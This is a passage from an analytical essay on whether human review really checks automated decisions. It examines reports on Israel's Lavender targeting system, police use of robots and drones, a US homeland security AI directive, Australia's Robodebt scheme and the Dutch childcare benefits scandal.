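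The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account in a reply to the Guardian. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who might be one, and that the supposed system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. Its directives required analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures called for separately assessing the civilian harm expected from each strike. In a later statement quoted by Ynetnews, the IDF said its tools had made a "human-led process" more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

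RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, points out that nobody can fully verify such reports without access to the army's systems. The London Review of Books says its own sources confirmed that Lavender was in wide use, which supports part of Abraham's account but not the 20-second figure. Kahn and colleagues consider the claim about seconds "likely incorrect", citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024. In their view, the results reflected how much certainty commanders demanded before a strike. The Jerusalem Post, summarising the same investigation, says an intelligence analyst vets each recommendation and a senior officer adds those that pass to a target bank. But according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Safak's *Israel's AI system used in Gaza attacks has decades of history*, the Washington Post also found that soldiers' evaluations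 took as little as three minutes.

The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. The IDF mostly described what its rules require, while the officers described what they did in the first weeks of a war, and a unit can skip a required check. The 20-second check would have been poor even if officers had spent longer on it, because it would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a man who had been given a militant's old phone.

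Lack of time may not have been the main problem. Common Dreams reports that the officer who spent 20 seconds on each target checked dozens a day, and sixty such checks would take only 20 minutes. He presumably had other work, but by his account the army had not asked him to check more carefully.

### How many reviewers it takes

Longer reviews require many more reviewers, as an example with invented numbers shows. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each recommendation can review 180 an hour. If 10% of them are wrong and the reviewer catches a fifth of the errors, about 14 of the 18 errors go through each hour. At ten minutes each, one reviewer can handle only six recommendations an hour, so the same flow needs 30 reviewers. The table is based on the assumption that people catch more errors when they have longer to look.

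| Time for each recommendation | Reviewers needed for 180 an hour | Share of errors caught (assumed) | Errors that go through each hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 | 20% | 14.4 |
| 3 minutes | 9 | 50% | 9 |
| 10 minutes | 30 | 80% | 3.6 |

An army that bought software to speed up its targeting will be reluctant to hire the other 29 reviewers. In a 2021 book quoted by Abraham, the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, hoped that a machine would remove the "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. An Israeli intelligence source quoted by The Conversation said having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

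Whether human approval is a real check depends on how much staff time the army is willing to give it. At ten minutes each, reviewing 37,000 names would take about 6,200 hours, or roughly five weeks for 30 people working 40 hours a week. Israel had called up some 300,000 reservists and could have staffed a slower review, though it may have had few people with the right languages and training, and commanders wanted targets at once.

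### Information that could have come out differently

Thirty reviewers with ten minutes each would still achieve little if they all read the same software-generated summary. They need evidence that could contradict it, such as the original intercept or a recent photograph of the house. Even several human sources may be no better than one if they influence each other.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, describes such a failure. In August 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of Army Rangers, an elite American infantry force, in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. They were 20 hours into a firefight when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location, wounding two Rangers, one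 of whom nearly lost his sight.

Ramos had experience, authority, and several sources of information, none of them an AI. But all his men expected the same enemy, which may have affected what they saw. Three sources that are each wrong 10% of the time will all be wrong together in one case in 1,000 if their errors are independent, but in one case in ten if the second and third follow the first.

He concludes that people should keep making the lethal decisions in close ground combat, because a machine cannot judge whether a child by the road is playing or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. He also thinks an AI that compared sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. His story therefore supports having machines check human decisions at least as strongly as it supports requiring human approval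 for what machines do.

### Permission to disagree

A reviewer who notices a mistake must also be able to act on it. Rules on government algorithms usually give reviewers this power on paper. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

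Green argues that none of these rules reliably protects people. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having a clerk click a button to approve each one. Discretion helps only if officials use it well. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were, and American judges have often overridden risk scores to jail defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. The documents that call for meaningful human involvement do not define it precisely. Similar failures have occurred in welfare systems. Green's evidence comes from civilian government and laboratory studies, so it may not fully apply to soldiers, but armies face less outside scrutiny that could expose their mistakes.

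Some of the guidance Green reviewed treats frequent disagreement as a sign that human oversight is real. This is a bad measure, because a reviewer who rejected 18 of the 180 recommendations at random would look independent. On average, he would catch about two of the 18 errors and block about 16 good recommendations.

How an agency handles disagreement with an AI system affects how often its reviewers disagree. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. This may deter careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing much less work than disagreeing. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures could tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The fault would then lie with senior officers, and a more alert reviewer could not correct it. In a London Review of Books article on Israel's systems, a man called David,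 whose unit compiled target lists, said his commander felt a need to show some success to keep the leadership's support. A reviewer who rejects half the list in such a unit may be removed from her job.

A reviewer who rejects an AI system's recommendation is in one respect safer than a soldier who refuses an order. Rejecting bad recommendations is part of her job, so she isn't disobeying anyone and doesn't have to show that an order was manifestly unlawful. Her superiors can take this protection away by setting a quota or ordering her to approve a particular target. She will also feel less protected if a man she removed from the target list later kills someone, because the system will have recorded that she removed him.

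### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that human operators can similarly protect the reputations of an automated system and its makers. When the system fails, the operators take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. The pilots made serious mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, and they had to take over just as their speed readings became unreliable.

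Green describes a similar pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology and the police chief all blamed the officers. The chief called it sloppy investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they had chosen to use such a system. But the detective could have investigated the match before arresting anyone, so he deserves more blame than an officer whose orders allow only 20 seconds to decide and no access to the evidence.

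Reviewers should still carry some responsibility, because someone who will never have to answer for a wrongful approval has little reason to read the file. But if a reviewer is blamed for every militant she lets go and never for approving a civilian as a target, she will approve nearly everyone. It seems fairest to hold her responsible for what she could have found out, and her commanders for the pace, staffing and error rate they accepted. Ramos told his commander at once that the order to fire had been his decision and his responsibility. He was right, but the same words from the reviewer who had 20 seconds would mostly protect her superiors.

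### Training and better design

Many of these faults look fixable, and Kahn and colleagues are fairly hopeful. If West Point's training explains why cadets followed the AI's wrong advice less than half as often as civilians, armies could give similar training to everyone who reviews targets. Software can help too. Green cites studies in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. He also cites an evaluation which found that child-protection staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

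Explanations and training have not made human oversight reliable either. Green cites studies in which explanations of an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Green sees a deeper problem in organisations adopting a machine because it does a job better than people, then asking the same people to detect its mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation".

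That irony is less damaging than it sounds, because the captain does not have to be better than the software at everything. Her review is useful if she has information the software lacks, which is why independent information matters so much. For example, she may be worse at comparing a million phone records but still know that a particular phone has changed hands.

An army could also measure whether its reviewers catch errors. Airport security offices do this by occasionally inserting an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a harmless bag and recording whether the screener notices. A targeting cell could add known errors to the review queue, with a safeguard so that nobody acts on them. If reviewers missed most of the planted errors, the army would know that their approval was a formality and could slow the queue or add staff.

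Green wants agencies to produce evidence of this kind before they start using an algorithm, and to win public approval for it. Armies will not publish how to fool their targeting systems, but they could show the results to a committee of legislators in private. These measures can repair oversight where the people in charge want to find mistakes, but they offer much less protection against a leader who wants the machine's recommendations approved.

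### Catching an error and refusing an order

Suppose a president orders the arrest of 200 journalists, and software finds their addresses. A conscientious captain checks each one, removes a dentist who has the same name as a columnist, and corrects three outdated addresses. Her checks make the crackdown more efficient, yet they count as meaningful oversight by every standard in Green's documents.

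The person approving the arrests needs information, time and skill with the particular task to catch the machine's errors, whereas refusing the president depends on knowing what the arrests are for and being willing to say no. A conscript who can't tell a good facial recognition match from a bad one might still refuse to arrest a newspaper's entire staff. Nobody ordered the participants in the aircraft experiments to do anything wrong, so the experiments don't show which of them would refuse such an order.

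The reports about Lavender involve both problems. Listing a man with no connection to a militant group was an error, and a better review might have saved him. But Abraham also reports that the army systematically attacked the people on its list while they were at home, usually at night with their families present. If so, that was a policy, and correcting every mistaken identity would not have ended it. Stopping it would have taken refusals by officers who thought it was wrong. The IDF maintains that it does not carry out strikes when the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

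Software can make refusal harder by dividing up the work. A captain who sees all 200 names will realise that they are journalists. If 200 reviewers each see one name, with a note that the person is suspected of fraud, they may all miss the connection. Reviewing each case on its own merits is a good way to catch errors, but it can hide what the cases have in common.

The system's response to a rejection matters just as much. Suppose each reviewer has an independent 10% chance of refusing an unlawful target. If the software needs only one approval and can offer a rejected target to a second reviewer and then a third, the target will be blocked only when all three refuse, which happens once in 1,000 cases. If all three must approve, it will be blocked 27% of the time.

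Some measures that help catch errors also make refusal more dangerous. An army can use a record of every rejection to find careless reviewers, but a ruler can use it to find the reviewers most likely to defy him and move them elsewhere before he needs their approval. Judges or legislators could keep the records instead, although a ruler who controls the army may still obtain them.

Adding reviewers serves both purposes. Spending ten minutes on each recommendation instead of 20 seconds would take 30 reviewers in place of one. They would catch more mistakes, and a leader would need more people to cooperate. They would also be harder to keep quiet. Six officers told Abraham about Lavender, but he published their account only when the war had gone on for almost six months.

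## Police use of force

Human rights law lets police officers kill only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life, and an officer has to judge that threat separately for each person she faces. Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* calls this a duty to "individuate" force. It contrasts this duty with the "categorical killing" allowed by the law of war, under which a soldier may shoot an enemy fighter because he is an enemy fighter, even while he is asleep.

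Force is harder to automate in policing than in much of war. A missile that homes in on a certain kind of radar only has to recognise that kind of radar, while a robot sent to a family quarrel would have to work out whether a man holding a kitchen knife means to stab his brother or was slicing bread when the shouting started. A government's maps and data on its own capital help a machine find people more than they help it judge them.

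### The rules for police officers

The main international standard is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), which a UN congress on crime prevention adopted in Havana. The principles guide national law but, unlike a treaty, do not bind states. Under the principles, officers must try non-violent means first and use force only if these fail or have no chance of working. Any force must be proportionate to the offence and to the officer's aim.

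The rules on guns are stricter, and they apply even in a state of emergency. An officer may fire at a person to defend herself or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest someone who poses such a danger or stop him escaping. In each case, she may fire only if less extreme means would not be enough, and she may shoot to kill only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". She should normally say that she is a police officer and give a warning, with time for the person to heed it. If she injures him, she has to get him medical help.

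Two of the principles deal with refusal. Under the first, governments must not punish officers who follow the principles in refusing an order to use force. Under the second, officers who kill or seriously injure someone on a manifestly unlawful order cannot use the order as a defence if they knew it was unlawful and had a reasonable opportunity to refuse. The Rome Statute does not protect soldiers from punishment for refusing orders. On paper, then, police have a firmer right to refuse than soldiers do, though many governments ignore the principles.

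### Heyns's argument

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions from 2010 to 2016. In a 2014 report to the UN General Assembly, he pointed out that police officers, far more than soldiers, must consider the circumstances of each case before using force, including the intentions of the person they face. He doubted that autonomous weapons could do this, because machines are poor at interpreting human intentions and subtle behaviour. They would therefore be unable to determine how much force the law permits. The same problem applies to "less lethal" weapons, since an officer who fires a rubber bullet must also use no more force than necessary.

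Heyns had doubts even about armed machines under remote control, because they generally cannot capture anyone. He said in UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights* that they "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", such as helping people in need. By 2016 he had concluded that fully autonomous weapons should have no role in law enforcement. But he thought that a machine could help an officer decide well where a person keeps meaningful control, and that the law should then expect more of the officer.

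Heyns also thought that sending unmanned systems against striking miners, even with less lethal weapons, would treat the miners as less than human. However, human police officers shot dead 34 striking miners at Marikana, South Africa, in August 2012. Heyns's argument shows what a lawful decision to use force requires, but officers often fail to meet those requirements.

Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement* (2024) describes a dilemma for designers. An officer has to keep reassessing a situation so that she can stop using force as soon as it is unnecessary. A machine with a fixed programme could not do this, while one that adapted to small changes in people's behaviour would be unpredictable and therefore beyond meaningful human control. Engineers could ease the dilemma by letting a robot hold back on its own judgement but requiring an officer's approval before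 it uses force. Its unpredictability would then mostly cause delays.

*A Hazard to Human Rights*, a Human Rights Watch report, points out that people know roughly how to behave in front of a police officer but may not know how to respond to a robot. A man frightened by the robot's arrival might back away or reach for his phone, and the robot might classify this as a threat. Better software may not solve this problem. Human Rights Watch also thought it unlikely in 2025 that a machine could talk someone down as an officer can. That prediction looks less certain because language models can already hold long, patient conversations, but an armed man might not listen to one.

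### Dallas, San Francisco and the Taser drone

The best-known American cases all involved machines under human control. On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, an Army reservist, shot dead five police officers in Dallas at the end of a protest march, then took cover in a community college building. Officers negotiated with him for hours. According to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018), he asked how many he had killed and told them how many more he wanted to kill. The police chief, David Brown, asked his team for ideas, and they attached about a pound of C-4 explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it to within a few feet of Johnson and detonated it. This was the first time an American police force had killed someone with a robot.

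Brown said his officers had improvised the plan in 15 or 20 minutes. He said he had asked how much explosive they were using and told them not to bring the building down, and "that was the extent of my guidance" (DW, *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb*, 2016). Two students were hiding in the building during the standoff. A grand jury declined to charge the officers. The authorities withheld the negotiation transcripts from reporters (CBS News, *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*), which made it hard for outsiders to judge whether killing Johnson was unavoidable.

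Any officer in the Dallas chain of command could have refused, and Brown, who said he would do it again, saw no ethical dilemma. But without the robot, officers would have had to walk down a hallway towards a man with a rifle or keep waiting. The robot let them kill him without risking another officer, though they might also have used it to deliver tear gas or a telephone. A department that had written rules for such a situation beforehand would have had more than 20 minutes to consider the alternatives.

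On 29 November 2022, after a new California law required police forces to get approval for their military-style equipment, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 for a policy that allowed robots to use potentially lethal force in extreme circumstances. The police wanted to be able to send in a robot with an explosive charge to breach a building or incapacitate a violent suspect, though they had no plans to give robots guns. According to the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), only the chief and two other senior officers could authorise using a robot this way.

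A week later, after protests outside City Hall, the board unanimously banned lethal robots for the time being and sent the question back to a committee. Some supervisors complained that nothing of substance had changed during that week, according to Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022). In nearby Oakland, police had wanted to arm robots with shotguns but settled for pepper spray when the public objected. Every robot in San Francisco's plan had a human operator, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have applied to it. In this case, elected supervisors and the people who lobbied them restrained the police.

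Axon, the company that makes the Taser stun gun, had a similar dispute in the same year. Its AI ethics board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial of drones carrying Tasers, which would have been used only where an officer might otherwise have fired a gun. Then, on 2 June 2022, nine days after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan. It would station remotely operated Taser drones in schools and other public places and surround them with cameras linked to AI. Fortune (2022) reported that the drone could ram an attacker to distract him if the Taser failed.

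Nine of the 12 members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned over the company's plan for Taser drones. They wrote in Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that the drones had no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings, and that constant surveillance would harm already overpoliced communities. Axon halted the project. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, had defended the drone as a way to save lives and let police confront attackers safely, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). The board could only advise, so it could not stop the announcement. Its members made the plan harder for the company to defend by resigning together in public.

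### Drones and robots on patrol

Most police drones and robots carry cameras but no weapons. In "drone as first responder" programmes, a department launches a drone when an emergency call comes in, and it usually arrives before the patrol car. Chula Vista, California, started the first in 2018. Many American departments have followed, and federal aviation regulators sped up approvals in 2025. A remote pilot watches the video and tells the officers on their way what to expect, but the officers still decide whether to use force.

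That information can prevent a shooting. In one call to Chula Vista's police, a man appeared to be waving a gun, but the drone pilot saw him use it to light a cigarette. Officers who knew it was a lighter had no reason to arrive with their weapons drawn. A blurred picture could lead to a shooting if it caused the pilot to mistakenly report a gun.

In 2023 the New York police put a Knightscope K5, a wheeled patrol robot with cameras, in the Times Square subway station. The robot had no weapon and could not arrest anyone. The police withdrew it a few months later.

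Some police drones carry weapons, mostly for crowd control. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana used remotely piloted drones to drop tear gas on farmers marching towards Delhi. Manufacturers were already offering such drones by 2014, when Heyns's report listed a South African riot-control drone called the Skunk, an American drone that could carry a shotgun or a grenade launcher, and another that fired an 80,000-volt dart.

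In these examples a person decides when to fire. But Heyns also mentions a German company's automatic system that released tear gas if an intruder ignored a warning and went further into a restricted area. That system fits the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, though it is more like a burglar alarm than a robot soldier. It would gas a saboteur or a child looking for a football, because it doesn't check who the intruder is.

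### Crowds and protest

Police face especially tight rules on using force against crowds. Under the Basic Principles, officers should avoid force when dispersing an unlawful but peaceful gathering. At a violent one, they may use firearms only against the kinds of threat that would justify shooting anywhere else. The UN Human Rights Committee set a stricter standard in 2020. According to ICNL's *General Comment No. 37*, a guide to the committee's text, police must never use firearms to disperse an assembly. The committee also wrote, as quoted by Human Rights Watch, that fully autonomous lethal weapons "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly".

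Software would struggle to pick out the violent people in a crowd. Peaceful demonstrators wear helmets and gas masks, and some carry mock weapons to make a point. A person who throws a punch may be defending himself against a counter-demonstrator. Even a fairly accurate system would make many mistakes, because most people at a protest are doing nothing wrong. If 20 of 10,000 demonstrators were throwing bottles, software that spotted 95% of the throwers but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 19 throwers and about 100 peaceful people. Roughly five in six of the people flagged would be innocent. An officer working from the same list would at least have to walk up to each person before using her baton, which would give her a second look.

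A police officer can also hold back without refusing an order. If she is told to clear a street, she can repeat the warning or wait while an old man gets to his feet. Her commander may not notice, but the crowd has another minute to leave. Soldiers rarely refuse orders, whereas police officers make small choices like these at every demonstration. These choices probably prevent more injuries than open refusals do, and they would be the first thing lost if a ruler replaced the officers with machines.

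A remote officer can still refuse orders but has fewer reasons to. She sees the street through a camera and may not hear what people are shouting. No neighbour will recognise her, and the ruler can station her in a barracks on the other side of the country, among colleagues he trusts. She cannot help someone she has hurt or arrest someone who throws a bottle. But the crowd cannot injure her, so she has less cause to fire in panic.

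If no officer is involved, someone has to write the rules before the crowd arrives. The person who writes "disperse anyone who stays after the third warning" will not see the woman who stayed because her leg was broken. Far worse rules are also possible. A swarm of autonomous drones could in theory be instructed to kill everyone carrying a poster, as KCLU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* describes, without any officer having to look at the posters.

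Such machines might suppress a protest without being deployed. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, argues that the threat of automated violence could keep a tyrant in power with little or no actual violence. People have sometimes protested because they thought security forces might not shoot, and security forces have sometimes defected when they saw how large the crowd was. If people are sure that the machines will fire, they have good reason to stay home, and the remaining human officers then never see a crowd that might have led them to defect.

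### The case for a robot that can wait

The case against excluding AI starts from the reason police officers most often give for shooting someone, which is that they feared for their lives. Arkin argues that a robot can wait because it has no life to protect. This applies even more to police than to soldiers, since officers more often face one person in a place they can seal off. If only a robot is in the room with an armed man, self-defence is no longer one of the reasons to fire under the Basic Principles. The main remaining reason is to protect other people, and if nobody else is in danger, the robot can wait for hours or let the man break it.

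Heyns accepted part of this, writing that technology which lets a state moderate its force also gives it a heavier duty to do so. A police force that owns such a robot would have less excuse for sending in a frightened officer with a gun. But Dallas suggests that police may instead treat an expendable robot as a safer way to kill.

Officers' restraint can also fail the people who need the police. At Uvalde, officers waited 77 minutes before they confronted the gunman, while wounded children lay in the classrooms with him. A machine could have gone in at once, because fear of his rifle would not have held it back. Smith's proposal to put a drone in every school was a poor one, but he was right that the police need a better response to such attacks.

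Officers' restraint is also uneven. In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force* (2019), the economist Roland Fryer found that Black and Hispanic people were more than 50% more likely than white people to experience some kind of force in encounters with the police, such as being pushed against a wall or handcuffed. The gap narrowed but remained after he accounted for the circumstances. He found no such difference in police shootings. Critics replied that his data covered only people whom officers had already decided to stop, which could hide bias in the decision to stop them. If officers hesitate less before using force on some people, an argument that relies on their hesitation is weaker for those people, who most need the protection.

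Human Rights Watch concedes that armed machines would feel no fear or anger and that officers also violate people's rights, sometimes egregiously. But it argues that a machine would lack compassion too, and could absorb the biases of its developers and training data, for example by judging a disabled person's movements to be threatening. Amnesty International worries that police forces would connect these weapons to the biometric databases they already have. An independent laboratory could test a machine for bias by showing it thousands of staged encounters, which is hard to do with an officer's split-second judgement. If the police refuse to allow these tests, the same bias could go undetected on every street where the machines patrol, including bias that a ruler had added on purpose.

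These arguments support some uses of robots more than others. A robot's ability to wait is a good reason to send an unarmed one through a door first and have officers decide what to do about what it finds, but it doesn't justify letting the robot choose whom to hurt. This ability is least relevant at protests, where the police are rarely in mortal danger and a government has the most to gain from machines that obey.

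### The Homeland Security directive

The United States Department of Homeland Security employs immigration agents, border officers and the Secret Service, so its rules on AI affect many armed officials. In 2026 the department revised Directive 139-08, which governs how it buys and uses AI. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the directive still forbids the department to rely solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or denials of government benefits. The new version adds that using AI for support work, such as translation, does not count as sole reliance. The directive does not cover armed robots, but it is relevant to police use of force, which often begins with a decision to arrest someone.

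The ban covers only sole reliance, so an agent who glances at each file before arresting everyone a program names arguably complies with it. The department also changed its rule on human oversight. The January 2025 version required oversight of any AI that affected people's safety or rights, and of AI used for significant or final decisions. The revised version requires it when a use is "high impact", meaning the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Officials might avoid the requirement by describing the output as one factor among many.

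A larger change is that the department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans on certain uses, after coordinating with other officials and recording the reasons. A waiver cannot override statutes, regulations or government-wide policy, so agents would still need a judge's warrant wherever the law requires one. But where only the directive requires a person to take part in a decision, one official can remove that requirement, and agents who might have objected to an arrest would not have to be asked. The officer can also waive the ban on letting AI alone deny someone a benefit, a decision that few people outside the office would see.

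## Civil servants and automated decisions

A ruler who wants to use the government against his critics needs civil servants to cooperate, because they decide whom the state can identify, tax, detain or leave without money. Before police can arrest a journalist, an official has to find her address. Officials can also hurt her without the police, by auditing her taxes, cancelling her passport or stopping her pension.

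Civil servants rarely get an order as stark as the one at Józefów. They apply rules to thousands of small cases, and they exercise restraint mostly through their discretion, which is their freedom to decide how, or whether, a rule applies to a case. Governments began automating that discretion in the 1960s, so there is already a record of what happens when software makes these decisions.

### From the counter to the computer

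In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that welfare workers, police officers and teachers make policy as well as carry it out. Rules never cover every case, and staff never have enough time, so the habits they develop become the policy that people actually experience.

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes what happened to this discretion in the Dutch student grants office. Its officials once knew many of their students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were doing. They could also be petty, and might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department decided that a student who arrived by car could pay for his own education. By the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposals. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided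 alone, and a person looked at a case only if the student objected.

Dutch speeding fines changed in a similar way. Until 1990 a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each let a driver off. Then cameras began recording violations and a central agency sent out the fines automatically. A driver who could prove that a road sign was missing could no longer get a reduction. At first the agency left its telephone number off the penalty notice.

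Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moved from caseworkers to the people who design the software, since someone has to decide what a vague term in a statute means before a computer can apply it. The designers of the student grants system chose a reading of the travel expense rules that a court later rejected. This shift matters for the refusal argument because a minister who wanted to deny grants to student protesters once needed hundreds of officials to go along with it, and now needs only a few designers. A designer who refuses can hold up every case at once, but the minister can overcome her refusal by replacing one person.

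Bovens and Zouridis cite research which found that decisions complied with the law much more often when software fully supported them. Most of the remaining errors occurred where the software covered only part of the problem and officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis suspect that an office where people merely operate the computer may be worse than either full automation or none. Their conclusions concern large agencies that apply if-then rules, and they left open whether the same would be true of policing or nursing.

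### How Robodebt worked

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. People's entitlement depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office had only the total that each employer reported for a longer period, often the whole year. The department's software divided that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared at the time.

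Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year. The software averages this over all 26 fortnights and assumes she earned A$500 in each, including the 13 when she was on benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of such rules), she seems to have been overpaid by A$200 in each of those 13 fortnights, or A$2,600 in all. The department adds a 10% penalty and bills her for A$2,860, although she owes nothing.

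The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but had treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. A royal commission, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, described these changes in its 2023 report. The law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the report's overview. The department left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online. In the pilots, only about 40% of recipients had made contact. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

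The government expected to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At 20,000 files a year, the compliance officers would have needed 43 years. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week. Even compliance officers who never refused anything had limited the harm, because each could handle only so many cases.

### Who objected to Robodebt, and who hid the objections

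Officials raised the legal problem before the scheme began. In November 2014 David Mason of the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, wrote that averaging was not consistent with the law (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). In January 2015 his colleague Andrew Whitecross told Human Services that Social Services did not support the proposal. A February memo to ministers acknowledged that the law would have to change, but the proposal that went to cabinet in March did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was needed.

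Frontline staff objected too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, complained in early 2016 that staff had to ignore evidence that people owed nothing. "We are being asked to commit a fraudulent act," she wrote. A year later she emailed Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, fearing that others were misleading Campbell. The Canberra Times reported that Taylor retired in July 2017 after her warnings had no effect. Another former employee told the commission that whenever staff raised concerns, managers answered that the system was "working as intended", according to The Qldr's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*.

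Some senior officials concealed the problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the cabinet submission. It also found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. The commission called both cases serious corrupt conduct, cleared four other people, and found too little admissible evidence to refer anyone for prosecution. According to Macdonald, Wilson had emailed concerns about averaging in January 2015, so an official who objects to a policy at the start may still help to defend it later.

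The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system complied with the law, and ministers cited his report in response to critics for the next two years. Members of an administrative tribunal repeatedly cancelled debts based only on averaging. The department corrected those cases but continued to pursue the others. The scheme collapsed in November 2019, after two recipients had sued and the Solicitor-General had advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.75 billion. The inquiry found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*.

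Robodebt supports the refusal argument only in part. The compliance officers who used to check each case might have caught many of the false debts, but the department had designed the scheme to run without their checks. The officers who remained noticed the error and reported it, but could not stop the notices. In the 2015 pilots, before the online system existed, staff processed cases by hand under the same rule, and false debts still went out. Senior officials could have stopped the scheme but did not, and litigants and government lawyers outside the two departments finally ended it.

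### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials stayed in the chain of command and did much of the damage themselves. The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit in advance, and parents must pay part of the childcare cost themselves. After a television programme exposed a benefit fraud by Bulgarian gangs in 2013, politicians demanded a crackdown. Officials already applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which a parent who could not prove she had paid a small part of her share had to repay the whole year's benefit. If she had received €10,000 and could not account for €500 of her share, she owed the full €10,000.

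From 2013 the authority also used a risk model that learned from past cases and scored each application. Staff then reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model counted the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and the reviewers received no explanation of why it had flagged someone. They therefore had no way to tell whether their suspicion of a parent was sound. Other investigations began without the model. In one, officials stopped payments to more than 200 families because they suspected the families' childminding agency.

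Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in March 2017 that it had treated those families wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on her memo, and parliament learned of it only in 2020. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Journalists, a few members of parliament and the families' lawyer forced the matter into the open. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry said tens of thousands of parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and in January 2021 the government resigned. Palmen later became the junior minister responsible for compensation.

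A person reviewed the flagged cases, but this did little for the parents because the reviewers were enforcing a harsh rule that the courts had approved. A machine that followed the law would have enforced it too. The case also counts against the hope that officials will use their discretion to favour the weak, since officials first chose the harsh reading of the statute. They could have used their discretion better throughout, because when the Council of State reversed its position in 2019, it held that the same law allowed the authority to reduce a repayment in proportion to the parent's mistake.

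### Officials who refuse a leader

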